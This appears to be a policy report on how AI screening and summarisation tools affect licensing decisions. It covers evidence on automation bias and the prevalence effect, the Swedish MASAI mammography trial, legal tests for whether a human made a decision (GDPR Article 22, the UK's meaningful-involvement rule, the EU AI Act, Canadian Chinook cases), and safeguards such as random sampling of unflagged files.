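People sometimes follow a biased tool closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias of a simulated AI. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no reason in the applications to reject the recommendation. An official who has only skimmed a file is in a similar position because they have seen nothing that contradicts the tool.

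People can also give advice more weight when it fits a stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They gave it no more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

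A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It was run soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for Dutch officials once memory of the scandal fades.

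In these experiments, people trusted the algorithm no more than a human expert. This doesn't prove that officials resist bad advice from machines, because people may trust both too much. Sánchez cites a study in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human expert. Before a regulator introduces a screening tool, officials have usually read files without any advice, so the relevant comparison is with officials who receive none.

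### Problems in unflagged files

All of these experiments gave people a wrong recommendation. The best measurement of what happens when a tool instead fails to flag something comes from breast screening. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI marks. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be unusual.

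A drop like that would undo most of the benefit of using a screening tool as a second reader. In the earlier example of 10,000 renewals, officials found 450 deficient files alone and about 493 with the tool. The second figure assumes that they still read unflagged files carefully and caught 90% of the 75 deficient files the tool missed. If the missing flags cut that rate in the same proportion as in the mammogram study, to about 49%, officials would find only 462 deficient files in total, which is 12 more than they found alone instead of 43 more.

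A missing flag also suggests that a problem is unlikely, and people are worse at finding things they seldom encounter. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools, such as hammers, in pictures cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. One reason is that people who keep finding nothing learn to stop searching sooner. *The message matters* summarises this research and notes that many later laboratory experiments have found the same effect.

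The effect also appears in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but only 12% in the session. Knowing they were reading for a research study may also have made them more attentive, so the higher share of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

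Screening makes problems rarer in the unflagged files, which staff have the least reason to read. In the example of 1,000 renewals, 5% of all files have a problem, but only about 1.2% of unflagged files do. A more accurate tool would leave even fewer problems in the unflagged files, so an official checking them would find problems less often and might well miss a larger share of those that remain. The official would still miss fewer problems in total, unless their vigilance fell faster than the tool improved.

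How far the prevalence effect carries over from pictures to files is a matter of judgement. Someone searching a picture decides when to stop, but an official who has to record the expiry date of every certificate must find each one, however rare expired certificates are, so the effect should be weak. It is likely to be stronger when an official reads 60 pages for anything worrying, because they can skim and can stop at any point. Prevalence also varies with the type of problem. Inadequate training records are common, judging by the board audits described earlier, whereas an official might go years without seeing a forged medical certificate.

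### The Swedish mammography trial

The best reason to think that people and screening tools can work well together also comes from breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

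AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results, which cover the cancers radiologists missed. The measure is interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
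|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, and presents this as fewer missed cancers. That difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial shows only that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure. The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

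This is much stronger evidence than the eye-tracking study of ten readers, but the two are compatible. Radiologists may well search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing and still find more cancers overall, if the AI points them to enough cancers they would otherwise have missed.

Licensing is unlikely to get the same result simply by adopting a similar tool, mainly because a person read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. If a share d of examinations gets two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1 + d readings instead of 2, and the saving is:

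saving = (1 − d) / 2

A saving of 44% means that the AI removed the second reading from about 88% of examinations, and the other 12% still had two readings. Every examination kept its first reading, so this method could never save more than half of the readings. A licensing office where one official reads each file has no second reading to remove. To save as much, it would have to leave some files unread or have staff read only parts of them.

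Having a radiologist read the lower-scoring scans also mattered for safety. In the study of different AI versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 13% or so had lower scores, and one radiologist would have read them under the MASAI rule. If a licensing board opens only flagged files, nobody is there to find the problem applications that the tool doesn't flag.

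The Swedish researchers could also count missed cancers, because a cancer that radiologists overlook usually produces symptoms eventually, and the trial followed every participant for two years. When a board renews a licence based on a forged certificate, the forgery may never be discovered. A board running a similar trial could measure the hours saved quite easily, but to count misses it would have to pay staff to investigate a sample of renewals thoroughly, including ones the tool hadn't flagged.

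Finally, the radiologists were specialists in a narrow task. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the German programme interpret hundreds of images a week under standard double reading. When the AI marks an area, they can check it by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that this easy check may explain why AI helps more in such tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, where testing a suggested conclusion takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one independently. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one wouldn't by itself help physicians recognise when it was right.

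Licensing includes both kinds of task. Checking a flag on an expired certificate resembles looking at a marked area on a mammogram. Judging whether a three-page summary fairly represents 200 pages of allegations is much closer to open-ended diagnosis, and the MASAI results provide little evidence about it.

### Time pressure, reading order and loss of skill

Patent examiners provide some of the best evidence on time pressure, because the US patent office predictably gives them less time per application as it promotes them. Like licensing officials, they decide from documents whether an application meets a legal standard, though a patent is not a licence in the sense used here. Frakes and Wasserman, in a study that *The Patent Lottery* (2026) cites, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional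 patents were of below-average quality. No AI was involved, so this is evidence about the time an official needs to find grounds for refusal, with or without a tool.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial without that pressure. Eight Colorado adjudicators who decide unemployment claims tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. They worked on ten past cases a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Quality reviewers who didn't know how each questionnaire had been written found no clear difference between the two sets.

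All eight adjudicators said they needed to edit the tool's drafts, and on complex cases the editing used up the time they had saved. That is a fairly encouraging sign that they were checking its work. But they had no backlog, they knew researchers were studying them, and managers had helped select them. Reviewers preferred the questionnaires the adjudicators wrote unaided to those that colleagues had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues can't say which of the trial's conditions explains this preference. Staff with a full caseload, such as the DBS caseworkers described earlier, may check less than the Colorado adjudicators did, but the trial didn't test this.

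Whether people see a tool's output before or after examining the material themselves affects their accuracy, at least in visual search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people searched mammograms for rare cancers. Those who searched each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks immediately, and raised no more false alarms. A summary that caseworkers see first, as at the DBS, probably influences what they look for in the documents. However, reading 80 pages before seeing the summary takes far more time than looking over an image, and would defeat much of the summary's purpose.

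Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In another study that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a radiologist would meet in practice, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the absolute figures.

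If experience helps reviewers catch the tool's mistakes, a tool that erodes their skill also makes them less likely to catch its mistakes. The most direct evidence that AI can erode skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced it to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have become less vigilant, but the patients may also have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to tell whether the change lasted.

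Loss of skill among licensing reviewers is a concern but has not yet been shown. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns of "regulatory deskilling" at the agency, where reviewers who rely on the AI tool Elsa to synthesise evidence may have less contact with the evidence itself, but gives no measurements. The mechanism is plausible, particularly for new staff. Experienced officials have read enough complete files to suspect that something is missing from a summary, but recruits who have mostly read summaries have had far less chance to learn what a complete file should contain.

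## When does the law treat the decision as made by a human?

When a council officer reads an AI summary and signs a taxi licence renewal, the signature alone doesn't establish that the officer legally made the decision. That also depends on whether the licensing legislation lets the officer delegate any of the decision to a machine, and whether the officer actually exercised the power or only approved what the software produced. An officer who has approved every unflagged file for months may have stopped deciding without ever meaning to delegate.

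### Handing the power to software

Legislation usually gives a licensing power to a particular minister, official or board. Under a long-standing rule of administrative law, they can't delegate it unless the legislation allows this, expressly or by implication. Some legislatures have made specific rules for software. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated decision only where another legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Software could therefore renew a permit on payment of a fee, if another law allowed it, but it couldn't decide whether somebody is suitable to run a security firm. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act is more permissive, letting the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treating those decisions as the minister's own.

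The law is less clear where the legislation doesn't mention software. *When AI starts making administrative decisions*, by the law firm Torkin Manes, says it is mostly unresolved in Canada how far a tribunal may delegate its authority to AI. In the UK, a regulator that leaves the decision with an official can still break the rule against fettering discretion, which requires a decision-maker to consider each case rather than apply a fixed policy mechanically. Jenner & Block's *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* suggests that a claimant could argue this if a regulator relied too heavily on an algorithm. The firm thinks claims of irrationality or unfair procedure are more likely, for instance where a refusal rests on something the AI made up.

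The best-known case on whether a decision needs a human mind is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax case. A tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter offering to settle Pintarich's debt, including interest, for a lump sum. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and the rest of the interest was still due. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and that the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt as agencies automate their decision-making.

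The majority's view could hurt licence holders. If software renews a licence that no official has considered, the regulator might later argue that it never renewed the licence. But the majority described the facts as unusual, and the case did not involve a statute like section 495A that treats a program's output as a decision. The case also gives little guidance on an official who reads a summary and approves the application, because that official did reach a conclusion, however badly informed.

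### Scores that amount to decisions

European data protection law deals more directly with officials who approve whatever a machine produces. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A licensing authority would normally need the last exception.

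The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this rule broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weightings secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

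The CJEU held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried that if the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

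Regulators also describe their tools as preparatory. If a licensing authority buys risk scores from a vendor and refuses nearly everyone with a bad score, the scoring is probably an automated decision, even though an official signs each refusal. A flag that only leads an official to open the file is less likely to count as one. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals, most of the 135 flagged files had nothing wrong with them.

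The court didn't define "strongly", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The argument about a loophole between two organisations is also weaker when a regulator builds its own scoring tool, because the regulator has less of an excuse for not explaining the scores. The court didn't consider favourable scores either. In the renewals example, a flag rarely determined the outcome, but if the board renewed the 865 unflagged licences without reading the applications, the absence of a flag would determine the outcome every time.

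The EU may also change Article 22, which the European Commission has proposed amending in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states resisted this change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition and mainly clarifies when a contract makes an automated decision necessary. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the whole package in October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February. Parliament and the member states then have to negotiate, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

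### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act's provisions on this point have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their reliability. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

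Fully automated decisions are now easier to make lawfully. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result.

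The ICO set out what it expects of a human reviewer in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on which it consulted until 29 May 2026 (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- look at the decision before it takes effect, early enough to change it;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
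- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. The ICO says occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Approving or refusing a licence counts as a significant decision, and the ICO's examples include decisions on visas and permits.

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on hiring tools, gives the clearest illustration by comparing two uses of similar software. In the first, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, along with their CV, before deciding about each person. This counts as meaningful involvement. In the second, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.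 The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager entered them. The successful candidate in the same hiring round may still have had a proper human decision.

The manager had access to every answer the red candidates gave, so access to the file isn't enough for the law to treat a decision as made by a human. Most employers the ICO spoke to believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

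#### The same contrast in a licensing office

A licensing board closely reviews the files the AI flags and approves the rest unread, whereas an employer closely reviews the candidates the AI shortlists and rejects the rest unread. In the renewals example, the 135 applicants with flagged files therefore get a human decision and the other 865 get a machine decision.

The rules still apply to those 865 people's cases, even though they are pleased with the result. The ICO's guidance covers approvals as well as refusals, and the wording of the Act supports this. In the separate rules for law enforcement, Parliament limited significant decisions to those with an "adverse" effect, but it left that word out of the general rules. If the board's staff read one unflagged file in twenty as a spot check, they would read about 43, and the other 822 or so renewals would still be solely automated.

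The board can then either have an official properly consider all 1,000 files, and lose the time it hoped to save by leaving some unread, or accept that it is making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The safeguards would take little work for approvals, since hardly anybody will contest a renewal. But even if the board complies with data protection law, the licensing statute must also allow a machine to grant a renewal.

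The Act restricts solely automated decisions based even partly on special categories of data, which include health data. Without the applicant's explicit consent, such a decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and it must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. A taxi driver's file contains a medical certificate, so a council that renews unflagged taxi licences automatically needs a firmer legal basis than a board that checks only training records.

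Some automatic steps don't count as decisions because the software only applies a decision a person has already made. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. By the same reasoning, software that rejects every medical certificate more than twelve months old is probably just applying the council's rule. A classifier that scores applicants by their resemblance to past offenders is different because it evaluates each applicant.

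A board that renews licences based on applicants' own statements and audits a random 10% may well be outside the rules, because a computer that renews everyone who ticks the right boxes does not evaluate anyone. If the board starts using a classifier to choose which licences to renew without anyone reading the application, it will probably catch more problems, but it will also come within the rules.

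Summaries are harder to classify than scores. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that using AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to fall under the rules in most cases, because it has no legal or similarly significant effect. A summary of the evidence against a teaching assistant could easily have such an effect. Suppose the summary leaves out a colleague's account of an assault, and a caseworker closes the case after reading nothing else. The caseworker had the authority, and perhaps the training, to decide otherwise, but didn't take account of the relevant data. On the ICO's criteria, that looks closer to the manager with the red candidates than to the recruiter who read everything. If the caseworker reads the file as well as the summary, the law is much more likely to treat the decision as made by a human. The ICO hasn't said how much of a long file the caseworker would have to read.

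LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, notes that even a decision with plenty of human involvement can be subject to human review and transparency obligations under other parts of data protection law or under public-sector rules.

#### Who these rules protect

Data protection law protects living individuals, but many licences belong to companies. A casino operator or a reactor developer can't complain under Article 22 that software decided its application. A nurse, taxi driver or sole trader can, and perhaps so can a company director whose record the regulator scores as part of the company's application. This protection doesn't depend on how much harm a bad decision could do, so the rules cover an automated decision on a taxi licence but may not cover one on a chemical plant.

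The rules also protect the applicant rather than the people licensing is meant to keep safe. A passenger injured by a driver whose licence should not have been renewed has no right under Article 22 to human review of the renewal, because the decision wasn't about the passenger. In England, a neighbour can ask a court to review a grant of planning permission, but has to know enough about how the council reached its decision to identify a legal flaw.

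### Rules written for AI

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Of the licences discussed here, immigration is the clearest match, because the list includes systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is. The list also includes systems used to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, recruit staff or admit students. It has no general entry for licences, so a tool that screens planning applications, taxi renewals or nurse registrations is probably not high-risk unless it falls under another heading.

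A listed system is also exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Article 6(3) applies this to four kinds of system, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives modest examples, such as categorising incoming documents, indexing and searching files, and translating documents. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A visa office's document search would therefore probably qualify, but a tool that ranks applicants by risk would not. A tool that summarises each applicant's evidence is a less clear case, because it prepares the file for an official but may well influence the result. The provider is the first to assess whether its system is exempt, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that the system is merely preparatory.

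Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, although the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't set a minimum time per case, so an authority could formally meet most of these requirements with an official who has four minutes for each file.

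None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the Council agreed a new timetable (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

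#### The American "principal basis" test

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then test the AI before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

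This test has two advantages for licensing. It covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, so an application from a company can qualify. It also depends on how much the output counts towards the decision, so an official's signature doesn't exempt a tool. A chatbot that finds a precedent for an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is unlikely to be a principal basis for a reactor licence. But if a ranking determines which renewals nobody reads, it is very probably a principal basis for the decisions on those renewals. AI summaries are again hard to classify, because an official can sincerely say that the decision was based on the evidence while knowing that evidence only through the summary.

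The memorandum binds federal agencies, not the state boards that license most American doctors, accountants and therapists. It also relies on agencies to classify their own tools, and California's experience suggests that self-classification is unreliable. California law requires an inventory of high-risk systems, including ones that only assist a human decision. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that officials found six such systems in use, a year after reporting none.

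### What courts have decided about Chinook

Canada's Federal Court has ruled repeatedly on permits processed with Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to display applicants' information, organise files and help officers prepare their reasons for a decision.

In *Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Canada's Federal Court considered an Iranian applicant's claim that AI had in effect decided to refuse him a work permit. He wanted to start a business installing lifts. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the permit, partly because the business plan forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without any evidence of clients. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled input for the decision, but held on the evidence that a visa officer had made it. He considered the use of AI irrelevant and wrote that to hold otherwise "would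 elevate process over substance". The court's job was to judge whether the process was fair and the refusal reasonable.

The ruling is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, doesn't use AI for decision-making and doesn't recommend decisions (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). The court therefore hasn't shown how it would treat a tool that does evaluate applicants. Visa applicants are also entitled to less procedural fairness than a doctor whose licence is at stake, because they have no right to enter the country. And Justice Brown certified no question of general importance, which an appeal in a Canadian immigration case normally requires, so the ruling remains the view of one judge.

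He also cited the presumption that an officer has reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. The presumption is sensible when the officer had to go through the file to write about it, but less convincing when software displays selected facts, because the officer can then write plausible reasons without opening the documents.

Other applicants have failed when they objected to Chinook in general terms. In *Raja* (2023), the court wanted evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook something important. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes another case, in which the court dismissed the applicant's concerns about Chinook as speculation rather than "clear evidence".

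Applicants have done better by attacking the reasons for the refusal. Karas and Asadi describe three study-permit cases that applicants won this way. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were largely stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The court said that such phrases are not automatically improper, but it found the reasoning illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not engaged with a detailed study plan. Justice Grammond didn't find that Chinook had caused this, but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. Of these rulings, his comes closest to addressing the problem of a summary that leaves something out. In *Mehrara* (2024), the officer doubted that the applicant's study plan made sense but did not address the evidence that it did.

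An applicant who needs to prove what the software did may find that the evidence no longer exists. In *Ocran* (2022), the applicant pointed out that the department hadn't kept the Chinook spreadsheets, but the court decided the case on other grounds, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista held that the court didn't need the deleted material to review the refusal, though he cautioned that systematically deleting it may not be best practice, particularly where it includes risk indicators. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such technology.

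All of these cases began with a refusal. The department also uses statistical models to sort visitor-visa applications, and for the most routine ones a model can approve the applicant's eligibility without an officer considering it. Officers make all the refusals, which protects applicants reasonably well. But applicants don't contest wrongful grants, so judges are much more likely to see an officer's badly reasoned refusal than a model's approval of eligibility.

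### Does requiring a human reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and objected that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The experiments on reviewers described earlier partly support this claim. Green also objected that by assuming people can provide this oversight, the policies legitimise tools that would be unacceptable without it. The vendor can say that its product only advises, and the agency can blame the official when something goes wrong.

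The renewals example shows how this might happen. A board would hesitate to let software that misses a fifth of the problem files renew licences by itself, but might accept it on the understanding that a human makes the final decision. But if staff read only the flagged files, they can't catch the problem files the software missed, which are probably why the board asked for a human.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to adopt an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject that justification.

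Other scholars accept much of the evidence but draw different conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a person may be involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as giving an explanation, taking responsibility or treating the applicant with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify which purpose the person serves and design the whole system around it. This approach works well for refusals, because an applicant may value a hearing even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate, but poorly for wrongful grants, where the person is mainly needed to catch errors. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux treats the weakness of human overseers as a problem of institutional design. He argues that legislators should assume overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and build in checks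 on them, such as requiring them to justify their decisions or decide in groups.

The ICO's work on recruitment gives each side some support. Most of the employers believed that a human was deciding when often no human really was, which is the false comfort that Green describes. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) also refers to inconsistent use of meaningful human involvement. On the other hand, the ICO could call those rejections automated only because it had a legal test based on what managers actually do. Without a requirement for human involvement, the employers could have used the tools in the same way, and the ICO would have had less reason to check.

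Green's point about evidence is harder to answer, because a regulator can meet the ICO's criteria without showing that its officials ever notice when the tool is wrong. It can meet them by giving officials the training, authority and information to overrule the tool, and by having them consider every file.

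## Which safeguards keep the decision with the reviewer?

Some safeguards work even when an official stops paying attention. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, combines these with training that relies on the officers themselves. Its tools sort some work-permit applications and can approve an applicant's eligibility, using rules written by staff rather than AI. An officer then makes the final decision. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) states that officers "are trained to not let the triage results influence their decisions", which works only if they can set those results aside. For a similar tool, covered in IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the department also has two safeguards that don't depend on an officer's self-control. It keeps the sorting rules out of the user manual and picks random files for full manual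 assessment twice a week.

### Reading the documents before the summary

Reading a summary first can influence what an official looks for in the file. To prevent this, the official can read the documents and record a provisional view before opening the summary. Software can enforce this by locking the summary until the official has entered that view.

The best evidence for having reviewers read a file before they see the AI's result is Kunar's mammogram experiment, in which people who searched each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers. No regulator discussed here has tested this order on case files.

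Reading the documents before the summary also takes longer. In the earlier example of an hour-long case, the summary cut 30 minutes of reading to 6, plus 6 for checking. Reading the documents first restores the 30 minutes, and comparing them with the summary adds 6, so the case takes 66 minutes, longer than without the tool. A regulator can spend that long only on cases where a mistake would have serious consequences. For other files, the official could read two or three core documents before opening the summary. This would expose a misleading account of the medical certificate, but not a clinic's letter on page 41 that the official didn't read and the summary omitted.

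Recording officials' provisional views also lets a regulator measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes doing this by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement after receiving wrong advice. A regulator can't make that count unless officials record their first judgements.

### Full reading before refusals and high-consequence grants

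Canada's rule that only officers can refuse an application is the clearest working example of a safeguard for applicants. In the visitor-record process described in IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool can approve eligibility on routine files, but an officer does the security and criminal checks and can overturn the approval. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that officials can still assess eligibility 87% faster on simple visitor-visa files, though that figure covers one step of the process and does not measure accuracy.

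The tool's sorting can still influence the officer. Data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry, who reviewed the work-permit tool, warned that officers might examine a file less strictly if they knew the tool had approved it. In its reply, IRCC also acknowledged that officers might refuse more of the files the tool had not approved. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes an immigration lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that is right, officers read little of a file before refusing it.

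Wrongful grants need a matching rule because applicants won't appeal against them. The regulator can list in advance the decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as renewing a surgeon's registration or closing a barring referral, and have an official read those files in full whether or not the tool flags them. The list shouldn't depend on the tool's own risk score, since that score may be wrongly low. If 5% of the 10,000 renewals in the earlier example were on the list, and the tool flagged them at the usual rate, officials would have to read an extra 455 unflagged files. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect and comes from the Swedish mammography trial, in which at least one radiologist read every examination.

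### Random review of unflagged files

Reading every high-consequence file doesn't reveal what the tool missed in the others. In the renewals example, 75 deficient files are among the 9,100 that the tool didn't flag, but the board doesn't know that. It can find out roughly by drawing unflagged files at random and reading them in full. In a sample of 300, the expected number of deficient files is:

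300 × 75 / 9,100 ≈ 2.5

The chance that the sample contains none at all is:

(1 − 75/9,100)^300 ≈ 0.08

So about one time in twelve, the board would read 300 files, find nothing wrong, and still have 75 deficient licences on its books.

If a sample of n files contains no deficient ones, the rule of three, applied earlier to the DBS's tests, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the deficient share of the whole pile. If that share is p, the chance of drawing n sound files in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The statistician Hanley set out the rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof that a technique is safe.

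For a clean sample of 300, the bound is 1%, or 91 of the 9,100 files. A tighter bound costs more reading, here at half an hour per file:

| Clean sample | Upper bound on share deficient | Files among 9,100 | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 273 | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 91 | 150 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 46 | 300 |
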